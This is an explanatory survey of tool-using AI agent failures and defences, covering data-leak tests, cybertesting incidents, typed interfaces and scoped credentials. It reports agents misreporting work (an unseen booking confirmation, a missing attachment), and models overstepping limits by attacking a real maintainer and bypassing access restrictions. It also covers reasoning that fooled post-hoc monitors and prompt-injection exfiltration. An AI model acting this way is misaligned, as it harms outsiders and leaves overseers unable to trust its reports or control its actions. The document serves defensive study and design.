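*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. It covered 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as processing a refund, onboarding an employee and booking a flight. Nobody attacked the agents. The environments contained sensitive and irrelevant data alongside what each task needed, so what an agent saw depended on which tools it called. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs.

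Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every criterion for both correctness and safe data handling, depending on the model, task set and institute. One model scored 58.3% on Singapore's six tasks in Singapore's version of the test environment and 35.0% on the same tasks in Korea's. The details of a test environment can therefore change the result considerably, even when the scenarios and criteria are shared.

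In one flight-booking run, the agent reported things it had never observed:

1. The agent clicked "Pay". The browser tool advised it to take a snapshot to see the changes, but it only waited.
2. It said that it could see a message confirming the payment. No tool output contained that confirmation, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.
3. It clicked again, waited without taking a snapshot, and described a page of reservation details.
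4. It created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed".
5. It told the user that the booking was complete.

The agent could have taken a snapshot to see the page. The calendar entries made the error worse, because anyone who later checked the calendar would find what looked like separate confirmation of the flight.

Another agent in the same task behaved better. It reported that it could not find the confirmed itinerary and asked the user for the details. Asking a person is useful only if that person can see the missing fact, and the simulated user had no access to the booking either. It invented a confirmation number, flights and a price, and the workflow continued with those details.

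In another task, an agent wrote in an email that it had attached the employee handbook, but the call that sent the email contained no attachment, so the judge model marked this as a failure. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. One disagreement concerned an agent that had read the titles of some software issues but not the text, which contained sensitive data. The judge counted this as safe handling, but the human reviewer counted it as untested because the agent had never faced the choice of whether to disclose the data.

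In a few flight-booking runs, the agent decided that the website was a demonstration. In one run, it responded to a card error by looking for a test payment button. In another, it could not open the external booking site and made up reservation details, on the grounds that it was in a "demo/test environment".

### Uncertainty about whether the environment is real

The hardest case is when an agent cannot tell whether its whole environment is real, because that changes the consequences of every action. A purchase costs money in a live shop but is harmless in a replica, and designers try to make the replica look the same as the live shop.

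In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

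UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July after detecting unusual data transfers from its research systems. Evidence from the transfers did not depend on the agent's account of its actions.

If the model attacked only because it did not know that the maintainer was real, telling it so should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in replays without internet access. The researchers condensed the original run into a work summary, a routine step in long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for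 up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sampled run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm.

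In September, Anthropic published a similar analysis of incidents in its own testing. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Its researchers later showed the outputs from this run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

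Both groups changed what the model saw and measured what it did next:

| Researchers | What they added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 16 pieces of information in the work summary | Continued in every sampled run |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | The same information and an explicit ban | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Anthropic | Technical signs that the system was real | Noted this possibility far more often (88%, up from about 11%), but still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs |
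| Anthropic | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never used the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Anthropic | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Anthropic | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

Evidence that the environment was real changed what the model said much more than what it did. Explicit bans and recent reminders had more effect. It is less clear why Anthropic's one-line label worked when the UK institute's additions did not. Anthropic placed the label in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan, while the UK replays began when the model was about to submit the code. Older reminders had a weaker effect, which suggests that position matters. Testing this would require placing the same statement at different points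 in the same run.

An agent also needs to know whether it has permission, which is separate from whether its target is real. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. In replays, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

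### The agent's beliefs are hidden too

Checkers cannot directly observe what an agent believes. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents to Claude's belief that the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. It now describes Claude's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias in Mythos 5. All the clearly invalid arguments they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. The researchers suspect that training which favours task completion caused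 the bias, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught such behaviour reliably.

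Newer models did better in the UK institute's wider test of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, so the institute could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Both groups studied cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

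### Unintended actions on live websites

Ordinary web tasks have also led to unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from testing and staff use in which Claude exploited a software flaw, got around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

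An agent may know little about what happens when it submits a form. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. A practice form and a police form can have the same boxes and button, and neither has to show who reads the submissions.

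The police did not know where the tip had come from until Anthropic notified them, 81 days after it was submitted. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date of the notification as 7 October. The action was in principle visible in the agent's log throughout, but a log only helps a checker if someone reads it or has a program search it for actions that affect outsiders.

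### What the organisations changed

UK AISI strengthened its test environments, added monitoring, and no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes further changes made after the July incidents. A classifier now monitors for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced safeguards must check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents often look for other ways forward when it has none.

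Anthropic also advises testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the stated fact becomes false and the agent may doubt whether what it sees is real, but the instruction still applies.

### Four remedies at the supplier's website

Suppose that at 10:00 the laboratory's agent has put two bottles of buffer in the supplier's basket, at a total of €184. The manager's limit is €200. The agent does not know four things:

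- A colleague ordered the same two bottles through the laboratory's account at 9:30.
- The supplier will raise the total to €212 at 10:02.
- The payment page will time out without showing a confirmation.
- A warehouse worker has just broken the supplier's last bottles, which the stock count still includes.

If the agent reloads the basket at 10:03, it sees the new price, €212, and can stop. The reload does not show the colleague's order, which is on another page, or a price change that comes a second later. An agent can also see evidence and explain it away, as Mythos 5 did, so the harness itself should compare the total with the limit.

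A separate script can find the colleague's order by reading the account's order history before payment, and report a possible duplicate. After the timeout, it can look for the new order too. But it cannot find facts that the supplier has not recorded. The order history and the confirmation email also come from the same supplier system, so their agreement does not show that the bottles exist.

After the timeout, the agent should report the payment as "unknown", not as "done" or "failed", and should not pay again until someone has resolved it. But the agent can report only the doubts it has considered, and it might not act on the doubts it reports. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite a possible risk of real harm, it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it withdrew the doubt and claimed to be certain that the environment was simulated.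 A rule in the harness that blocks new purchases while a payment is unresolved would apply even if the agent ignored its own doubts.

An agent can learn from a label that the shop is live and that payments will charge a real card. Someone has to keep the label accurate, and a single label may not fit the whole environment. In the Korean flight-booking task, for example, the calendar was real even when the agent thought the booking site was a demonstration. A correct label also does not define what the agent may buy, so the manager still has to state the spending limit.

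None of these remedies reveals the broken bottles, because the supplier's system will not show the shortage until someone tries to pack the order. If the manager needs the plate by Friday, the practical protection is to order early enough to leave time to buy the buffer elsewhere.

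## Typed interfaces and the errors they catch

A typed interface is a set of named operations, each of which runs only if its arguments match a declared form, called a schema. This lets the harness distinguish a purchase from a page reload, which it must do to enforce a rule that blocks a second purchase. The interface catches malformed requests and gives other checks exact values to test, but it cannot detect a well-formed request for the wrong thing.

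### One call from schema to postcondition

The laboratory's ordering service might offer this operation:

```json
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item": { "enum": ["BUF-1X", "BUF-10X"] },
      "bottles": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10 },
      "max_total_eur": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "order_key": { "type": "string", "minLength": 16 }
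    },
    "required": ["item", "bottles", "max_total_eur", "order_key"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

BUF-1X is ready-to-use buffer, while BUF-10X is a concentrate that a technician must dilute tenfold. The model chooses the item and the number of bottles, and the harness fills in the manager's spending limit and a key that prevents duplicate orders. The last line of the schema forbids extra fields.

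A call then goes through six stages:

1. The server validates the arguments against the schema.
2. A program checks the preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the operation runs, such as the supplier having enough bottles in stock.
3. The harness makes a policy decision about whether the agent may place this order for this job.
4. The supplier's system applies its own authorisation rules and executes the order.
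5. It returns a structured result, with the order number, item, quantity and total in separate fields.
6. A separate query checks the postcondition, which is a state predicate that should hold once the operation has run.

Zhu and Cai recommend keeping the model's proposal, the harness's policy decision and the service's final authorisation separate. The following calls show what the stages catch if each bottle costs €92 and the limit is €200:

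| Arguments chosen by the model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| BUF-1X, "two litres" | Validation fails because the number of bottles must be an integer |
| BUF-1X, 3 | Validation succeeds, but the policy check blocks the order because it would cost €276 |
| BUF-10X, 2 | Every check passes, and the laboratory receives concentrate instead of ready-to-use buffer |

The schema cannot catch the overspend because the price is not one of the arguments. Lowering the maximum to two bottles would work only until the price changed.

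In the third call, the supplier has the item, the total is €184 and the order record matches the request. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it chose an item code for what the manager called "buffer". A postcondition that compares the record with the call's arguments will therefore always pass. To catch the mistake, someone has to derive the postcondition from the plate's protocol, which specifies the concentration.

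Rejections can also help the agent correct itself. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends returning errors such as an out-of-range value to the model so that it can adjust the call. But an agent that learns why a policy check failed may also learn how to get around the check, for example by splitting an order for three bottles into two smaller ones.

### A timed-out order sent twice

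A valid order for two bottles can still go wrong if the connection drops after the supplier records it but before the confirmation arrives. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) uses this kind of failure to distinguish callable tools from operable ones. A tool is callable if an agent can send it a valid request. It is operable if the agent also gets enough information or protection to continue safely when something goes wrong.

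Let $h$ be the history in which the order went through and $h'$ the one in which it did not. Wang writes $\Gamma(h)$ for what the interface shows the agent after $h$, and $A^{\text{safe}}(h)$ for the set of actions that are then safe. The agent has a problem if

$$\Gamma(h) = \Gamma(h') \quad\text{and}\quad A^{\text{safe}}(h) \cap A^{\text{safe}}(h') = \varnothing.$$

The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, and no available action is right in both. Ordering again buys the buffer twice if the first order went through ($h$), and stopping leaves the laboratory without buffer if it didn't ($h'$).

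The interface can solve this by letting the agent look up the order, which makes the two histories distinguishable. It can also make it safe to send the order again. An operation is idempotent if it has the same effect whether performed once or several times, and an idempotency key gives an order this property. Munjal sets out the procedure in conference slides on building tools for agents:

1. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry.
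2. The server saves the key and the order in a single transaction, so it cannot save one without the other.
3. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without placing another order.

If the supplier's server ignores the key, a retry will still place a second order. The key must also identify the purchase rather than the attempt. If the model generated a new key for each retry, the supplier would treat the retries as separate orders, so the harness fills in that field in the laboratory's schema.

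The payments company Ripple documents an interface in which a request can carry a key that lets the server recognize duplicates. If a duplicate arrives while the first request is still running, the server returns a message to retry later. If the same key arrives with different contents, the server returns an error. This second rule is useful with agents because a model may rewrite a request between attempts, for example by changing an order from two bottles to three. The key is optional, and without it every request runs independently.

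The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 makes such keys more important. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that clients can no longer resume a broken response stream and must send the request again under a new request ID. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. Stopping work does not undo an order that the supplier has already recorded, and the request ID cannot prevent a duplicate because it changes with each attempt. The tool's designer therefore has to add a key that stays the same across attempts, as in the laboratory's schema. A paper from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, also warns that the new request model does not make side effects safe to retry.

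Some operations need no key because repeating them has no further effect. Munjal recommends setting quantities rather than adding to them, so that a repeated request for two bottles leaves two in the basket instead of four.

### Dry runs, allowlists and declared reversibility

In a dry run, a service works out what a call would do without doing it. A dry run of the order could return the full product name, a total of €184 and a delivery date. The manager or a program could then notice the words "10X concentrate" and catch the wrong item before paying for it. The price can still change before the real order, so that order must include the spending limit. A dry run also cannot test steps it skips, such as the bank's approval of the card.

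An allowlist names the permitted operations and blocks all others. Unlike a list of prohibited operations, it does not require anyone to anticipate every dangerous one. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) describes a GitHub system in which the main tool server gives agents read-only access. A separate, permission-controlled job handles writes, and an allowlist determines which tools an agent can see. Agents also waste calls on tools they don't need. In one GitHub workflow that only had to scan local file changes, the agent called a repository search 342 times in a single run, which was 58% of its tool calls.

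Allowlists work better when operations are narrow. If filling a basket, emptying it and paying for it are separate operations, the harness can permit filling and block payment by name alone, which it cannot do if one operation handles all three.

A tool's interface can also specify whether the tool's effects are reversible. Wang distinguishes read-only, reversible, compensatable and irreversible operations. An order that the supplier will cancel and refund is compensatable, because a second action offsets the first. The Model Context Protocol has simpler labels for whether a tool is read-only, makes destructive changes, is safe to repeat or interacts with outside parties. If a label is missing, the protocol defaults to the riskier value.

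These labels leave out some of what a delegator needs to know. Placing an order adds a record without destroying anything, so a developer could truthfully label it non-destructive even if the supplier never accepts cancellations. The labels can also be false. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) point out that a server could declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They advise using the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, and relying on sandboxes or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

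### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

After the policy check blocks an order for three bottles, the agent could order two and then one. Each order costs less than €200, but together they cost €276. A limit of $L$ per order allows $n$ orders to cost up to $nL$. To enforce the manager's real limit, the harness has to check the running total before each order:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \le L,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of order $i$. The total must include orders whose outcome is unknown. Otherwise a timeout would free up money that the supplier may already have charged.

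Information leaks are harder to track than spending. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of the content can use an agent with all three to extract the private data. The protocol's maintainers cite a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code.

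In the laboratory, an agent might read a plate plan that lists unpublished compounds, then open a supplier's page that contains a planted instruction. If the order form had a field for delivery notes, the agent could follow the instruction and write the compound names there. The text would be valid, the order would be within budget, and the agent would be permitted to read both the plan and the page. The schema above prevents this because it has no free-text field for the model to fill in.

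A more general defence is to apply rules to the whole session. Once an agent has read private data and opened an untrusted page, the harness can require approval for any call that sends text outside the laboratory. Model Context Protocol maintainers also argue for judging risk by session, because users often combine tools from several servers and no single tool definition describes the combination.

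### What the July 2026 protocol revision specifies

The Model Context Protocol seems to be widely used. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the July revision, servers must validate all tool inputs. A tool may also declare a schema for its results. If it does, the server must return results that match the schema, and the client should check that they do.

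The revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now carries the information a server needs to interpret it. A server that has to keep a shopping basket between calls returns a handle, such as a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. If a tool needs a missing detail or a confirmation partway through a call, the server returns a request for input and the client repeats the original call with the answer.

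Requests sent over the web must also carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway between the agent and the server can use this name to block a tool without reading the rest of the message. The server must reject a request if the name in the header doesn't match the one in the message, which prevents a caller from showing the gateway one tool and using another.

Some of the protocol's safety provisions are only recommendations. For example, there "should" always be a person who can deny tool calls, so a client without one may still conform. A handle such as a basket number does not prove that the caller owns the basket, so Kearns advises tool designers to have the server check ownership on every call. The model carries the handle in its context, where an error or a planted instruction can replace it with someone else's.

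Zhu and Cai conclude that the Model Context Protocol does not establish that a tool is safe, that a server is trustworthy or that a successful call achieved what the delegator wanted. Even a server's stated identity is unverified, and the documentation for the protocol's Python kit, *mcp types*, warns developers not to base security decisions on that identity.

A specification also does not show that a particular server complies with it. The laboratory's staff can test some of this directly. They could send an order with a malformed quantity and see whether the server rejects it. They could also place an order from a test account, cut the connection, retry the order and count the resulting orders.

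### Controlled tests of interface changes

Wang measured how much such interface features help. Each comparison kept the task, starting state, model and injected failure the same and changed only the interface. The main results combine Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Injected failure | Feature added | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted call | A way to resume the same call | Recovery rose by 100 |
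| Loss of the running program's memory | A durable record of the call | Recovery rose by 100 |
| Response lost after the action took effect | Idempotency and related rules | Duplicate effects fell by 56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Data or permissions changed after planning | Conditions attached to the action | Unsafe actions fell by 50.0 (30.6 to 68.1) |
| Response reported the wrong outcome | A postcondition check | Incorrect final claims fell by 27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) |

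The 100-point gains reflect the interface more than the models. An agent cannot resume a call if the interface doesn't support resuming, and in these tests every model recovered when the interface did support it. Wang also found that showing models only the tools relevant to a task saved about 4,000 tokens of context on average, without making the right tool harder to find.

Postcondition checks reduced incorrect final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but had no effect for GPT. According to the logs, GPT received the evidence and could use it. It already avoided these errors without the check because it reported outcomes more cautiously. Wang concludes that cautious reporting can partly substitute for verification.

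GPT models in general still need the check, since most of the incomplete reviews by GPT-5.6 models in Smyth and colleagues' test misled the reader. A model that handles a suspicious tool response carefully may still overstate how much of a long task it has done.

The checks also helped when an operation had only partly succeeded but the response overstated the result. They improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points in these cases, although the interval was wide (25.9 to 77.8) because there were only 27 pairs of runs.

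Wang deliberately caused each failure, so the results show how much a feature helps when that failure happens, but not how often the failure happens in practice. Most of the environments were synthetic. When Wang repeated the safety tests on a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe actions, while the stronger ones produced none. This makes it less likely that the simulation caused the difference, but a small database is much simpler than a supplier's payment system.

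Postcondition checks were less useful for the robots that Bai and colleagues tested, although the checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. A likely reason is that Bai's checks covered single movements, while Wang's covered the state the task required.

### Screens trade meaning for coverage

A screen action contains almost no information about its purpose. A command to click at coordinates (640, 412) passes a type check if the point lies on the screen, but depending on the page, it could pay for an order, cancel it or do nothing. The command includes no item, quantity or total that a policy check could test, and no idempotency key to prevent a second click on "Pay" from making a duplicate payment.

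An agent that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard can operate software that has no API, which may include the supplier's website. Zhu and Cai describe the choice as a trade-off between the explicit meaning of typed calls and the reach of screens. They recommend typed calls where these are adequate, with the screen as a fallback under the same policy and record-keeping. Without the same controls, the fallback would become a way around them.

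For example, the ordering service might refuse three bottles because they cost €276. If the agent can also use a browser logged in to the laboratory's account, it can buy all three on the supplier's website. The agent might do this without intending to evade the rule, since users often want an agent to try another route after an error.

The laboratory could cover both routes in several ways:

- The harness could read the item, quantity and total from the checkout page and apply the same policy check before allowing the click. This would fail if it misread the page, for instance after a redesign.
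- The agent could use the screen to browse and compare products, but have to place every order through the typed operation. The harness would block the checkout page in the browser.
- The bank could enforce a limit on the card, which would apply to both routes. The limits that credentials can carry are a subject of their own, and a card limit would not catch an order for the wrong item.

Blocking checkout in the browser is the clearest control, but it requires the supplier to have an ordering API. Without one, the laboratory has to rely on the agent reading the page correctly, the card limit, and a person checking the order.

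### Device drivers and the Model Hardware Standard

A command to a physical device needs to declare more information than an order does. A command to dispense 100 into well A1 is ambiguous, because 100 could mean nanolitres, microlitres or millilitres. A driver, the software that translates commands for a particular device, can require a unit and reject any volume that the well cannot hold.

A measurement also needs a time, a calibration record and an estimate of its uncertainty. The time matters because a balance may return a plausible weight that it recorded before the robot filled the plate. The calibration record shows how the balance compared with a known weight. On Bai and colleagues' real robot, two cameras' estimates of the same object's position sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm. Neighbouring wells on a standard 96-well plate are only 0.9 cm apart, so an error of that size could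 lead the robot to the wrong well. Either position would pass a check that requires only a number in centimetres.

Retries are also harder to make safe, because dispensing 100 microlitres twice puts 200 in the well. A driver could use a key to ignore a repeated command, but if the power fails partway through, the driver cannot tell from the key how much liquid left the tip. A command to fill the well to 100 microlitres would be safe to repeat only if the robot could measure the current volume.

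In August 2026, Anthropic announced a limited research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer that lets different models operate programmable laboratory and manufacturing equipment. According to Zhu and Cai, each device exposes simple commands to read or change its current state. Written tags describe the device and the safety limits it enforces. Agents can reach the drivers through the Model Context Protocol, command-line tools or code.

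Anthropic and participating laboratories, initially the HHMI Janelia research campus, demonstrated the standard on microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, and in tasks such as aligning lasers. These demonstrations show that one interface can connect an agent to varied equipment, but not how often it works or how safely it fails. At the end of August, Zhu and Cai found no independent programme testing whether devices conformed to the standard, and the promised open-source release had not happened. Partners also described failures that needed an expert's physical insight to resolve.

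The tags can help an agent choose suitable commands, but they have to be accurate and complete. If a manufacturer enters the wrong maximum volume, the driver will enforce the wrong limit. Even with the correct limit, a robot can dispense a permitted volume of the wrong liquid. Zhu and Cai therefore want device interfaces to include dry-run modes and permanent records that link each low-level command to the original goal. They also want safeguards that work independently of the model, such as certified interlocks.

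Bai and colleagues provide independent evidence about robot interfaces, though they tested their own rather than Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. In simulation, changing only the interface raised Claude Code's success rate from 45.3% to 80.7%. On five matched tasks, letting it write short programs instead of issuing single actions raised success by 23.3 percentage points in simulation. On the real robot, programs did slightly worse than single actions, succeeding 36.0% of the time against 42.0%. Real grasps slipped and depth readings were noisy, so the robot benefited from the extra chances to correct itself that single actions gave it. A convincing test of the standard would therefore have to use real instruments, compare results with and without the common driver, and introduce faults such as stale readings, wrong units and interrupted commands.

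## Credential scoping and the limits of delegated authority

A typed interface lets a service check the form of a request, but before acting, the service must also establish who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to make it. An agent supplies that information with a credential, such as a password, an API key or a digitally signed token. Credential scoping restricts a credential to named resources, operations, amounts and times, which limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction.

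### Identity, authentication, authorization and intent

The buffer order involves four separate matters:

- Identity is who is acting, here the laboratory's ordering agent on behalf of the manager.
- Authentication is proof of that identity, such as a signature that only the agent's harness can produce.
- Authorization is what that identity may do, such as order buffer for up to €200.
- Intent is what the delegator wants, which is usable buffer in the refrigerator before the plate is due.

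A valid credential can establish identity, authentication and authorization, but not intent. When the agent orders the concentrate by mistake, the supplier can confirm only that the agent is genuine and may spend €184.

Authorization can lapse while a credential stays valid, because the credential records what the delegator allowed when it was issued. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives three ways this can happen: another agent has spent the budget, an earlier attempt at the same purchase has gone through, or the delegator has withdrawn permission.

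NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes giving an agent one's own password as a common pattern that leaves nobody clearly accountable. For example, if a manager gives an agent their password for a supplier's website, the supplier cannot distinguish the agent from the manager, so its order history attributes every purchase to the manager.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking three tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A service that checks all three can confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has permitted. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an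 account without sharing their password.

### The fields of a scoped credential

For the buffer order, a well-scoped credential might look like this:

| Field | Value | A request it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Item BUF-1X, bought through the laboratory's account | An order for BUF-10X |
| Operation | Place an order | A change of delivery address |
| Value limit | €200 for the whole job, including delivery | A third bottle, which would bring the total to €276 |
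| Expiry | 18:00 today | An order that the agent retries tomorrow |
| Audience | The supplier's ordering service | The same credential presented to another shop |
| Passing on | Not allowed | An order from a subagent |
| Required approval | The manager's confirmation of this exact order | A different order sent under the same confirmation |

The audience field identifies the service that should accept the credential. Without it, a dishonest shop that received the credential could present it to another shop and order in the laboratory's name.

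An approval needs limits of its own. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes tying each approval to an exact object and time period, then checking authorization again immediately before the action takes effect. Koch designed this for releasing software and manufacturing circuit boards, and does not claim to have shown that it works better in production. The same rule would stop an agent from using the manager's approval of two bottles after the basket has changed.

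South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits what the agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits what it may use or change. They recommend building on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. A supplier, for example, can check an item code but not whether a purchase serves "Friday's experiment". They also suggest having a model translate the user's plain-language limits into structured rules for the user to review.

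If the model has wrongly translated "buffer" as BUF-10X, the manager can correct the code during this review, before anyone issues the credential. If the manager approves the code without checking it, the mistake becomes harder to fix, because the credential then allows the agent to buy only the concentrate.

Narrow fields can still grant more than the task needs if the agent starts from an intrusive plan. Suppose one plan reads a single stock record, while another sends the laboratory's whole inventory to an outside forecasting service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, although the job does not. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for a plan $\pi$ that does the job well enough and satisfies

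$$A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions the plan requires and $G$ is the set already granted. The agent should ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

### Bearer tokens and holder-bound tokens

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. If the agent's harness writes the token to a log file, anyone who can read the file can use it to do whatever the token allows. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files. Many API keys are riskier still because they also give broad access to a service and stay valid for a long time.

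A holder-bound token works only together with a secret key that never leaves its holder. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, does this in three steps:

1. The harness generates a pair of keys, one secret and one public.
2. The server that issues the token ties it to the public key.
3. The harness signs each request with the secret key, and the supplier checks the signature against the public key.

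A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the DPoP signature. That signature covers the request's address and time but not its contents, so it does not lock in the item or the price. Payment systems can add that protection. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a particular transaction.

The model does not need to have access to any of these secrets. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each proposed operation and carries it out. Planted text cannot make the model reveal a password that was never in its context. It can still make the model propose a harmful order, which the intermediary will sign if it falls within the limits.

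### Buying the buffer with a €200 limit

*Provable Authority* proposes reserving money before issuing a credential that works only once. Applied to the laboratory, the purchase could proceed as follows:

1. The agent proposes two bottles of BUF-1X for €184.
2. The laboratory's authorization server checks that at least €184 of the €200 remains and reserves it. The check and the reservation form a single step, so no other request can claim the money in between.
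3. The server issues a credential for this order at this supplier, tied to the harness's key.
4. The harness sends the order, and the supplier checks the credential, the signature, the item and the total.
5. The supplier confirms the order, and the server records €184 as spent, leaving €16.

If the supplier rejects the order, the server releases the reserved money. If the connection drops, the server keeps the money reserved until someone finds out what happened.

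Holding the money is useful because an agent may send a different request after a timeout. Zhou and Zhang point out that it may change the arguments, split the order or switch tools, in which case an idempotency key no longer matches. If the agent split the order into two orders for one bottle each, the supplier would treat them as new purchases, but the authorization server would refuse both because the remaining €16 does not cover a €92 bottle.

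A supplier that accepts only a login and a card cannot read most of these fields. The laboratory could then use a virtual card that works only at one shop, for up to €200, until a set date. The bank would enforce those limits, but the harness would have to check the item code.

### Attenuation along a chain

If the ordering agent hands the purchase to a subagent, the subagent should receive no more authority than the ordering agent has. This rule, attenuation, applies at every step. If $A_0$ is the set of actions the manager permits and $A_i$ the set available to the $i$-th agent in the chain, then

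$$A_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0.$$

Cryptography can enforce the rule without trusting the agents. One of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further. The server computes a first signature $s_0$ from its secret key and the token's identifier. A holder who adds a restriction $r_i$, such as "BUF-1X only", computes

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, r_i)$$

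and passes on the restrictions and $s_i$, but not $s_{i-1}$. HMAC is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The next agent can therefore add a restriction, but it cannot recover the earlier signature it would need to remove one. The server has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and reject a token that someone has altered.

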